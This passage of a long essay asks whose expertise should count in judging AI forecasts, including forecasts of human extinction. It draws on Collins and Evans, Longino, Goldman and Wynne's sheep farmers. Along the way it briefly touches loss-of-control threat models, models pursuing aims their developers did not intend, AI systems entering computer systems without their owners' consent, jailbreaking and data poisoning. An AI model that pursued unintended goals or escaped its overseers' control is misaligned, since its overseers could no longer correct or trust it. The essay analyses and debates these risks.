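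*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) applies the point to general intelligence. Its sixteen authors include staff of Google and the AI company Hugging Face, and they presented it at one of the main machine learning conferences, so the argument has support inside AI too. They say that a vague goal produces bad science, because researchers who haven't said what they are measuring can count almost any result as progress. They cite researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with a wider scene as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether it resembled human imagination.

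Definitions of AGI are an example of the problem. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to measure, but few psychologists would accept it as a measure of intelligence.

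Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that psychologists, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have studied intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is. Whether it is a single scale is also disputed. This disagreement gives us equally good reason to distrust a company that announces it has built intelligence and a psychologist who announces that no machine has any. The paper considers keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out this compromise, but they fear that the word would go on feeding hype however carefully researchers defined it.

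The validity argument is much weaker when a model does the work itself instead of taking a test that stands in for it. Critics can ask how well a mathematics exam measures mathematical ability, but if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could check the proof without a theory of intelligence. Validity becomes a question again when somebody argues that a system able to prove the theorem could also run a company or defeat an army.

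### Owning the concept and knowing the machine

Even if linguists are the authorities on the word "understand", their authority doesn't determine what a particular system does. When astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in 2006, its orbit didn't change. Likewise, a model that can find flaws in a bank's software will find them whatever linguists call the process. Forecasts like Hubinger's depend mainly on what machines will be able to do.

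The specialists also disagree with one another. In February 2026 two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist argued that machines have already reached general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, "by reasonable standards", current systems "are generally intelligent". According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they don't rely on any single test but ask for increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another, from ordinary conversation up to olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several subjects. They think the best language models already meet both standards, and that general intelligence doesn't require the revolutionary discoveries that few humans make.

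Eight days later, Bender cited their article in her lecture as a new example of an old argument that defends language models by comparing them with Deafblind people. She considers the comparison dehumanizing, which may be a good reason to drop it, but the case based on conversation, medals and hard problems doesn't depend on it.

Bender answers more directly in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), where she and Nanna Inie write that even the "most flawless execution" of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. Taken alone, this sounds like a refusal to let any evidence count. Their better argument comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom they quote. In 1976 he complained about programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", and advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that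 it understood something.

McDermott's advice works because words like "understand" raise expectations. If a researcher says that a model understands medicine, and not just that it passed a medical exam, her listeners will also expect it to notice when a question makes no sense and to cope with a patient unlike any in the textbooks. Psychologists and linguists have long studied which of these abilities go together in people, and they know how to test for each one separately. A researcher who uses the word should answer when they ask which of these expectations she has checked. Their right to ask doesn't oblige anyone to believe them if they say the model will fail, and if she claims only that it can break into a web browser, a linguist has no special standing to dispute it.

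## The case that AI forecasts mix several kinds of expertise

A forecast of human extinction such as Hubinger's depends on what the models will be able to do. It also depends on who will control them, whether companies will notice trouble, whether governments will act in time, and how well hospitals and food supplies would hold up, most of which a computer science degree doesn't cover.

On this view, an AI forecast answers what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that draws on several fields, so nobody is an expert on the whole forecast. Forecasters should therefore respond to objections from anyone who knows one part of it well.

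Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree widely about when general AI will arrive and how risky it is. They want historians of technology, econometricians and cognitive scientists to help with the forecasts.

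They also cite a survey of AI researchers that looks like good evidence for the mixed view. The median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation needs economic deployment as well as ability. However, the survey's questions told people to think about feasibility and not adoption, so the 69-year gap probably shows how much the answers depend on the wording. (Language models did the main drafting of the RAND report, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

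Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They acknowledge that much of this debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, which their sample excludes, so their findings are weaker evidence about the forecasts that the public has heard of.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

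In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) look for a way to decide whose knowledge should count in a technical decision without simply asking who has the right degree. They begin with their own work as sociologists of science. A sociologist who studies physicists starts with no expertise in physics. After enough reading and conversation, she can discuss the physicists' work in a way that interests them, which Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. She will rarely acquire contributory expertise, the ability to add to the physics itself.

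They also describe an ability they call discrimination. A person who doesn't understand the science can often still judge whether a speaker has been reliable before, whether his claims are consistent and whether they look too self-serving. When Ball complains that interviewers don't ask where AI forecasts come from, he is asking for more discrimination. Discrimination is useful for judging a speaker, but it can't replace knowledge of his subject.

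Credentials matter little in this theory. A farmer can be an expert, and a scientist who speaks outside her specialism is in the same position as any other citizen. Collins and Evans later described the theory as an argument against both relying too much on science and being unrestrainedly suspicious of experts.

The theory sometimes excludes the public. In 1984 American aviation officials deliberately crashed a Boeing 720 to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. Television viewers saw a burning aircraft, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists knew that a steel pylon had gone into an engine, that the fire was less severe than it looked and that some passengers could have escaped. Videos of a chatbot's mistake or an agent's success can mislead people in a similar way.

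Collins and Evans also classify sciences, and this part of their theory bears most directly on AI forecasts. In some disputes, specialists will probably agree after enough experiments. In what Collins and Evans call historical sciences, specialists may never agree, because the question concerns one complicated course of events that nobody can rerun. A historical science is "reflexive" if people's actions also affect the outcome. Their example is global warming, which depends partly on political decisions about it. For such questions, they count knowledge of politics, policy and sociology as part of the technical expertise, alongside the natural science.

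A forecast of an AI catastrophe fits their description well, though they were not writing about AI forecasts. It is about a single future, which may change if people believe the warning. A political scientist would then belong in the group that makes the forecast, not just among the people who comment on it afterwards.

The theory is weaker on which fields belong in that group. Collins and Evans admit they have "almost nothing to say" about why astronomy counts and astrology doesn't, except that astronomy connects with sciences we already accept. They start from the "core-set", the small group of scientists whose work bears directly on a dispute, and Rip (2003) criticised this starting point in *Constructing Expertise*. The core-set for gravitational waves is easy to identify because few people have the equipment or the special theoretical knowledge. Nobody has an instrument for detecting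 future catastrophes, and the AI dispute is partly about who belongs in the core-set.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. British officials first said this would have no effect. On 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area and told farmers to expect the ban to last about three weeks. They then extended it indefinitely. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on long interviews with the hill farmers to explain what went wrong.

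The scientists' model came from studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. Caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, so the grass took it up and the sheep went on eating it. The farmers didn't find this mistake, but they found another. The scientists fenced sheep into plots on the hillside to test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce the contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open land would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

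According to Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the restrictions at first covered more than 4 million sheep on about 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom. The last ended only in June 2012. By then, relations between farmers and scientists had improved, at least locally. Farmers helped monitoring teams measure their sheep and discussed the results with the teams, and they came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who were open about what they didn't know.

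Collins and Evans think the sheep farmers' case shows two groups of specialists, one without formal qualifications, though people often cite it to show that the public has scientific expertise. The farmers had contributory expertise on sheep and hill land, but they lacked the interactional expertise to make the scientists listen. Only one group needs to follow the other's work, though, and whichever group can is responsible for combining what both know. Here the scientists should have learned enough about hill farming to use the farmers' advice.

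Collins and Evans separate this knowledge from the farmers' right to a say as owners. If London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have gained a right to be heard, but the farmers would still have been the ones who knew about sheep. Similarly, a translator whose job AI threatens has a stake and can fairly demand an answer from the companies. That stake doesn't make her forecast of unemployment more likely to be true, but her knowledge of what translators do all day might.

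The farmers' expertise also had limits. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site near their farms, and not from Chernobyl. Scientists replied that the mixture of caesium isotopes pointed clearly to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. The farmers were partly right, but knowing about sheep hadn't helped them much with this question. They distrusted the authorities because of the secrecy that had surrounded the fire.

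An AI critic would be in the farmers' position if she had specialist knowledge of something in the forecast and could make an objection precise enough to test against events. The biologists whom Smith told his readers to ignore come close, because they say that data are missing, and a company could check whether those data exist before it forecast a pandemic. A historian who points out that people have long told stories about rebellious machines explains something about the forecast's audience, but she hasn't warned the forecasters of anything like the fences.

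### AIDS activists and drug trials

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how American AIDS activists, though outsiders, persuaded researchers to listen when they called for changes to drug trials in the 1980s. One of them, Terry Sutton, hoped to join a trial of a drug that he thought might save his sight. The rules excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the same condition, which might have biased the results. Activists argued that such rules were cruel and also made the science worse, because desperate patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them.

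The activists began by learning the field's vocabulary. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and worked as a coffee-house waiter, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow activists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later considered Harrington a very sophisticated contributor.

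The activists also persuaded researchers that they spoke for patients. They argued on both moral and scientific grounds that trials should admit women, drug users and members of ethnic minorities, because this was fair and because the results would then apply to everyone who might take the drug. Doctors were already debating how trials should be designed. Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to get a clean result, from "pragmatic" ones, which try to reproduce the untidiness of ordinary medicine. The activists backed the pragmatic kind. They won changes to the trials, such as broader entry rules, and full voting seats on the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drugs.

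Collins and Evans use this case to show what interactional expertise can do. The activists' experience was relevant from the start, but they didn't get into the researchers' discussions until they could talk about it in the researchers' terms.

AI critics can copy much of this. They can learn the vocabulary and take sides in disputes that already divide AI researchers, such as whether general intelligence is a sensible goal. They will find it harder to copy the activists' bargaining power. Researchers needed patients to enrol in their trials and follow the rules, and activists could bring more than 1,000 protesters to the gates of a federal agency. Companies can train models without help from historians, so critics may have to work through governments or customers, who can make companies answer but can't always tell a good objection from a bad one.

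Epstein also warns that medicine, especially clinical trials, is more open to outsiders than most sciences. Patients in the trials knew firsthand how people behaved in them, but nobody has that kind of experience of an AI catastrophe.

Learning the language also changed the activists. Some leading activists moved towards the fastidious trials they had attacked, because they wanted at least some firm results, and others accused them of losing touch with patients. A critic who learns to talk like a forecaster may likewise begin to think like one, either because she has absorbed the habits of a new social circle or because she has discovered that the forecasters had a point. It will be hard for outsiders to tell which.

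### Three questions that engineers can't settle

Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's government department, apply a similar idea to AI forecasts in *Making AI Inevitable*. They ask whether general AI will transform society, leaving aside whether that would be good or bad. "Transformationalists" expect that it will. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, and weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it probable. The "skeptics" are a looser group. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-term technology forecasts but expect progress to follow a different curve, while strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that such forecasts are worth making.

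Fisher and Severini think that three questions divide the camps and that science can't prove an answer to any of them. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognise it if it did. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology. The third is whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or slow down. They picture the last question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress accelerates if each innovation makes the next one easier, and stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than people can remove them.

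The dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how hard it is to tell which curve a trend follows. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which can look exponential for a long time before it levels off. Skeptics can pick the wrong curve too. In 2005 Modis estimated that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

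Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof and that the debate needs more philosophers of history, science and technology, as well as epistemologists and political theorists. They also say that scholars in the humanities and social sciences have often dismissed questions about the very long run, especially when people from the technology industry raised them. The industry therefore argued about these questions without the discipline of academic publication, and Fisher and Severini think universities are partly responsible for the result.

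That criticism seems fair, but they overstate the burden of proof. They say that anyone who expects general AI soon must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. Yet AI could transform society even if its progress followed an S-curve, provided the curve levelled off above human ability. And if nobody can answer the three questions, philosophers can't either. They can show a forecaster that she has assumed an answer, which is a reason for her to be less confident, but that doesn't give them a forecast of their own.

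Fisher and Severini add that if enough powerful competitors believe general AI is inevitable, they will race to build it, and in doing so they may help make the belief true. This is what Collins and Evans mean by a reflexive question, and a political scientist is better placed to study it than an engineer.

### How fast society takes up a technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely largely on economic history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slower process of people adopting those products and organisations rearranging their work around them. They expect the rearranging to take decades. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came roughly forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings, retrained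 their workers and given each machine its own motor.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. When they call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that people and institutions will have time to adapt to it, as they did to earlier technologies, not that it is unimportant.

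Programmers, many of whom now supervise agents, have adopted AI faster than this. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that software is easy to test and that mistakes in it are usually easy to undo. Catastrophe forecasts are a bigger problem for their argument, because a catastrophe might not require the rest of society to adopt anything. An AI company can automate its own research without persuading anyone else to adopt AI. In the summer of 2026, models entered real computer systems whose owners had not adopted them. So the history of electricity is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of extinction.

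In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that a large model is better understood as a way of organising and passing on what other people know than as an intelligent agent. They compare it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, although none of them knows all of it. On this account, people should ask what such a summary leaves out, who gains from it and how it changes the way people produce knowledge.

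The comparison to a bureaucracy fits an agent trained to complete long tasks less well than it fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It is also less reassuring than it may sound, because a bureaucracy without a mind of its own can still do great harm by pursuing a target that nobody wants any more. If models are like bureaucracies, they may not want anything, but people could still find them hard to stop.

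### A forecast in six premises

Splitting a forecast into premises makes it easier to see which expertise it needs. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps and multiplied his probability estimates for them to get about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The example here is simpler but also has six premises.

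| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Fields that study it |
|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | Gains so far from more data and computing power; supplies of chips, electricity and money | AI research, economics, energy engineering |
| Research is automated | Trials in which agents do research; records of how laboratories use them | AI research, sociology of science |
| Progress accelerates | How far extra researchers sped up past discoveries; how far experiments limit the pace | Economics of innovation |
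| Goals diverge | Tests of whether trained models pursue aims that their developers didn't intend | Alignment research, philosophy, psychology |
| Institutions fail | How governments and companies have handled nuclear weapons, aviation and epidemics | Political science, history, sociology |
| Harm is extreme | What past epidemics and famines did; how food and power systems recover | Epidemiology, biology, engineering |

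Suppose that each premise has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones above it are true. The chance that all six are true is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26.

Now suppose that a political scientist persuades everyone that "institutions fail" deserves only 0.3. The result falls to

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. A premise about governments affects the total as much as a premise about computers, since lowering "trends continue" to 0.3 would have had the same effect. An AI researcher who knows a lot about three or four of the premises and guesses the others can therefore be badly wrong about the total.

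The political scientist's 0.3 may still be a poor estimate, because experts can know a subject's past thoroughly and forecast its future badly. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that on average they did little better than random guessing.

Multiplying the probabilities can also mislead, because the result is correct only if each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. People often estimate each premise separately instead. If each premise, considered alone, has a 0.8 chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 0.8, depending on how they are connected. It would be 0.8 if the premises had to be either all true or all false. Research automation and faster progress, for instance, are likely to occur together if either occurs.

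The election forecaster Nate Silver ran into this problem in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who survives the early stages has probably shown strength that will help him later, so 50% was too low for the later stages.

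Because the premises depend on each other, the work is also harder to divide among specialists. The political scientist has to estimate how often institutions would fail in a world where AI already does the research, progress has accelerated and some models pursue aims of their own, so she can't rely only on how often they have failed in the past. She needs enough interactional expertise in AI to understand that world. The AI researchers who describe it to her need to know enough about governments to tell her what matters, such as how many months of warning officials would get.

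A chain of premises also covers only one route to the outcome. A terrorist group could use an obedient model to make a virus, which would require neither automated research nor diverging goals. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is still a 20% chance of a catastrophe by some other route if the chain breaks. The total is then 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.2, or about 0.41. With "institutions fail" at 0.3, it is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2, or about 0.28. The political scientist's objection then lowers the forecast by about a third instead of more than half. Her objection might lower the forecast further if working institutions would also stop the terrorists, but she would need to talk to virologists and the police as well to estimate that.

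## The case that only the argument counts

Leaving technical claims to engineers, giving linguists authority over language and dividing a forecast among specialists all require someone to decide whose subject AI is. A fourth position avoids that question by holding that anyone may object to a technical claim, and that others should judge the objection by its reasons and by whether its predictions come true. If a historian points out a mistake in a forecast, her degree doesn't affect whether it is a mistake.

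### Trespassers and squatters

Noah Smith defends something close to this in his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne. Ballantyne had listed the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on religion, partly because philosophers of religion complain that Dawkins attacks straw men. Smith asks what makes these philosophers the owners of the subject. Clergy, sociologists and anthropologists study religion too, and several readers told Smith that many scholars of religious studies regard the philosophers as the trespassers.

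Smith argues that, in practice, a field is a community whose members mostly accept one another as experts and don't let outsiders judge them. This often works well, but a community can also occupy a subject without having earned it, which he calls squatting. One of his examples is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members cited one another and won Nobel prizes, although in his view their models bore little resemblance to reality. Other economists spent years refuting the models, but the school stayed dominant until critics such as Paul Krugman took the case to the public.

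Smith adds that outsiders can improve a field, partly because they may have fresh ideas. In one study, researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get workers to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group thought of more novel solutions for the other fields than for its own. Outsiders also give insiders competition and feel less pressure to agree with a consensus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued against the official guidance on masks, and the health authorities later admitted she was right.

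Smith accepts that cranks did harm in the same pandemic. The outsiders he counts as successes are easy to pick out now, but at the time people had to examine their claims. A novel idea can also be wrong, which matters more in a forecast than in a brainstorm about safety gear.

He also offers a rough test for squatting. Chemists can make things happen predictably and tell others how to repeat them, whereas literature, religion and philosophy have no such check. AI futurism passes only in part. Researchers can show that a model proves a theorem or breaks into a computer, but they can't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone, so agreement among people who forecast extinction is the kind Smith distrusts. The same is true of agreement among linguists that no machine understands anything. Smith's essay is also hard to reconcile with his column on the Coxon affair, which told readers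 not to listen to a group of biologists.

### Why a community needs outside critics

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), explains why even honest and competent researchers need critics who think differently. Data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses under different assumptions. Suppose that AI models complete longer test tasks every year. Someone who assumes that the tasks resemble real work will conclude that AI may soon replace researchers, but someone who assumes that the tasks leave out the hardest parts of the job won't.

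People who share an assumption rarely notice it. Longino therefore thinks that a community's agreement counts as knowledge only if members with different points of view have been able to criticise it. She sets four conditions:

- Venues: there are public forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- Uptake: the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Tolerating critics is not enough.
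- Shared standards: critics and members can appeal to the same public standards, which are open to criticism themselves.
- Tempered equality: the community includes every relevant point of view, but individuals need not have equal authority on every matter, whatever their training or record.

### Venues

The best evidence on venues comes from comparing AI safety research (mostly about losing control of AI) with AI ethics research (mostly about present harms). The two fields only roughly match the sides of the dispute over AI futurism, because many ethics researchers are computer scientists.

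Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They found that 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. However, they sorted papers by keywords, which put 51% of authors with at least two papers in a mixed category. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of criticism, because people who disagree seldom write papers together.

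In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety. They had a language model score how far each paper dealt with the other field's positions and combined the two fields' concerns, and they checked 272 of the scores by hand. On this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, and 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Many of the disengaged papers had no reason to engage. About a fifth of them dealt with robustness, such as making models resist attacks, and a paper on that subject can be good without mentioning ethics.

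Critics have places to publish, but the people their criticism concerns may never read it. A conference also can't help critics examine evidence about a model that only a company's staff have used.

### Uptake on both sides

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who works mainly on AI safety, is an example of a technical researcher who accepted part of a critic's argument. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) considers Émile Torres's argument that people who want to slow AI down belong to the same movement as those who want to speed it up. Häggström had thought this "patently absurd", but after reading Torres he accepted that there was some evidence for it, such as company leaders who sign warnings about extinction and then race ahead. He also became less keen to defend AI safety in public by appealing to the interests of distant generations, though he still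 thinks that argument valid. Torres's influence on him was real but limited, because he kept his view of the danger.

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who researches AI and the humanities, describes discussions in which people were not judged on their arguments alone. He compares attending a conference on the threats of AGI as a sceptic to attending a service of someone else's faith. A presenter would suggest that AI had disrupted the market less than people expected, then answer the audience's questions as if it were already destabilising the economy. In policy discussions, he writes, people apologised for sounding like sceptics when they raised doubts, and anyone who used unfamiliar vocabulary marked themselves as an outsider.

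Salvaggio doesn't name the presenter, and these are one person's impressions. He also calls AI "hopelessly stupid", which was a poor description of the best models even then, so his listeners had good reason to discount him on that point. But if the presenter did contradict himself, it doesn't matter that the person who noticed was a sceptic.

Ethics researchers have also studied some of the safety researchers' subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics papers on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from).

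Häggström complains that critics rarely address the main question. His case for extinction risk rests on the premises that people can build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power, that they can do so fairly soon, and that the machine may put other goals ahead of human welfare unless they align its goals with human values. A critic who thinks the risk negligible ought to say which premise fails. But Häggström notes that Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic of the industry, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", which rejects the conclusion without disputing any of the premises.

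Some critics do address the premises. A 2022 paper cited by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argues that fears of losing control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. This is a proper answer to one premise, though it has become weaker as models have improved. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright more often than safety papers did, by 1.48% to 0.34%. By Longino's conditions, that is better than silence if the rejection comes with reasons. Häggström also guesses at psychological causes of the critics' attitude, such as their politics, but he admits that this is speculative, and it doesn't address the premises either.

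### Standards and equal authority

AI ethics and AI safety share more standards than their quarrels suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model analyse the 163 papers that were not disengaged. About three quarters of those from each field discussed what evidence a safety claim needs. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks don't define what they measure, and safety researchers found that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true might be detecting negation instead. The fields agree less about forecasts. Häggström thinks a plausible chain of premises is enough to make a danger urgent, whereas Salvaggio wants to prioritise harms that people can already document.

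Under Longino's shared standards, a community also has to answer only the objections that bear on its goals. Salvaggio says that nobody at an AGI conference wants to discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and led to changes in how companies build cars. If the conference's goal is to prevent disasters caused by AI companies, the history of how carmakers came to build safer cars is relevant, and the attendees owe him an answer.

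Under Longino's principle of tempered equality, people can lose that claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), she holds that any perspective starts with the capacity to contribute, but that its holders can forfeit equal standing by failing to engage or to respond to criticism. A critic who keeps calling extinction science fiction after hearing the premises forfeits some of that standing, as does a forecaster who announces a percentage and won't explain how they reached it.

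### When people can't judge the argument

Suppose an official has to advise on Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. One expert tells her that the danger is urgent and another that it is negligible, and she can't follow either argument far enough to see who is right. The principle that only the argument counts doesn't help her, because she has to decide whom to trust. The experts' standing is evidence for that decision, though it has no bearing on whether an objection is sound.

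In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five sources of evidence for a layperson deciding which experts to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

**Arguments.** A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from how the argument goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, polished answers are a much weaker sign. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will look better than a genuine expert who isn't skilled at debating. In the AI dispute, Häggström thinks the critics' arguments fail when examined, while Salvaggio calls the evidence for AGI flimsy, and the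 official can't tell which of them is right. But she can often tell when a reply, such as "ghost story", doesn't address the objection.

**Agreement.** More experts on one side add weight only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose the official gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert who believes it has a 0.6 chance of doing so if it is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. Her opinion multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which raises the probability to 25%. An equally reliable second expert who reached the same view separately would multiply the odds by three again and raise it to 50%. But suppose he adopts the first expert's opinion 80% of the time, whether she is right or wrong. Together, their opinions then multiply the odds by

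(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 3,

so the probability stays at 25%. His opinion helps only if he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong.

This makes it hard to judge the AI dispute by counting the people on each side. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon would be stronger evidence for the official if they hadn't worked at the same company. The same goes for agreement between critics who write articles together. Goldman allows that an expert adds some support by hearing a colleague's reasons, looking for objections and finding that the objections fail, but outsiders seldom see whether this happened. Levy points out that scientists have to rely on one another, and that only someone who knows a field well can tell when they do so too much.

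Goldman treats credentials, such as degrees and professional posts, as a way for established experts to vouch for newer ones. Both sides have plenty of credentials, including Hinton's Nobel prize and Bender's leadership of the Association for Computational Linguistics. These recognise outstanding work on neural networks and on language, but no institution certifies people to forecast human extinction.

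**Interests and track records.** A financial stake is a reason to trust an expert less than a rival who has none, but people on both sides of this dispute have something to gain. Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of whom to trust, because anyone can check a prediction once its date arrives. However, nobody could check a forecast of human extinction that came true.

Levy concludes that laypeople who use these criteria to settle a lasting dispute are trespassing too, since each criterion takes expertise to apply. He thinks the criteria only extend the trust people already have, so whether someone finds the credentials of AI companies' experts impressive will depend on whether they trust the companies. He wants philosophers to stop looking for a test that novices can apply and to promote better trust instead.

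This is convincing about a citizen reading the news on her own, but the official has more options. She can hire someone with interactional expertise, who can follow both sides without working for either. She can also require each side to answer the other's objections in writing and publish the answers, which would give the dispute one of the forums Longino asks for. She still might not know who was right, but she could see which objections nobody had answered.

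## How a metaphor can carry part of a forecast

Philip Ball objected to the framing of extinction forecasts. A forecaster can reply that words like "explosion" only help explain the forecast to the public, and that the forecast itself rests on data. That is sometimes true, but in other cases the metaphor supplies a step in the argument, or even one of the numbers, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

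### Metaphors that scientists can't yet replace

The philosopher Max Black thought that treating a metaphor as a decorative way of saying something literal leaves out most of what it does. As *Metaphor and theory change* (Boyd, 1993) explains, Black held that a metaphor applies a whole system of "associated implications" to its subject, drawn from commonplaces about the thing it is compared to. Calling people wolves suggests that they are fierce, but it also invites a listener to think of hunger, packs and constant struggle, and nobody has fixed in advance where the comparison stops.

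Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, showed in the 1960s why scientists find metaphors useful. Physicists compared the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. They knew that both move and collide and that molecules, unlike the balls, aren't coloured. Hesse argued that the comparison could generate predictions because billiard balls also had properties that nobody had yet looked for in molecules. The comparison only suggests these predictions, and somebody still has to test them.

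Boyd distinguishes metaphors used to teach a theory from metaphors the theory needs, which he calls constitutive. A physicist who compares an atom to a tiny solar system can also describe the atom with equations. When psychologists began to describe thinking as information processing, they had no literal account of what the brain was doing, so the computer metaphor was part of their theory. Boyd thinks scientists can legitimately use constitutive metaphors to talk about something before they understand it, and correct their language as they learn more.

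Boyd's argument counts against dismissing a forecast just because it contains a metaphor. But he was writing about fairly mature sciences, in which experiments keep correcting the metaphor. People who forecast superintelligence get much less correction. A metaphor can also make rival ideas harder to accept. Finley (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*, argues that the habit of picturing the mind as a computer may explain some of the resistance to theories that thinking depends on the body.

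### Names that promise too much

Drew McDermott, whose advice to rename a program's "UNDERSTAND" loop came up earlier, was an AI researcher worried about his own field. In the abstract of McDermott (1976), *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he defends the willingness to explore weird ideas as the only way to make progress. But he argues that a researcher who names a program after the ability he hopes it has is "merely begging the question" until he shows otherwise, and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself.

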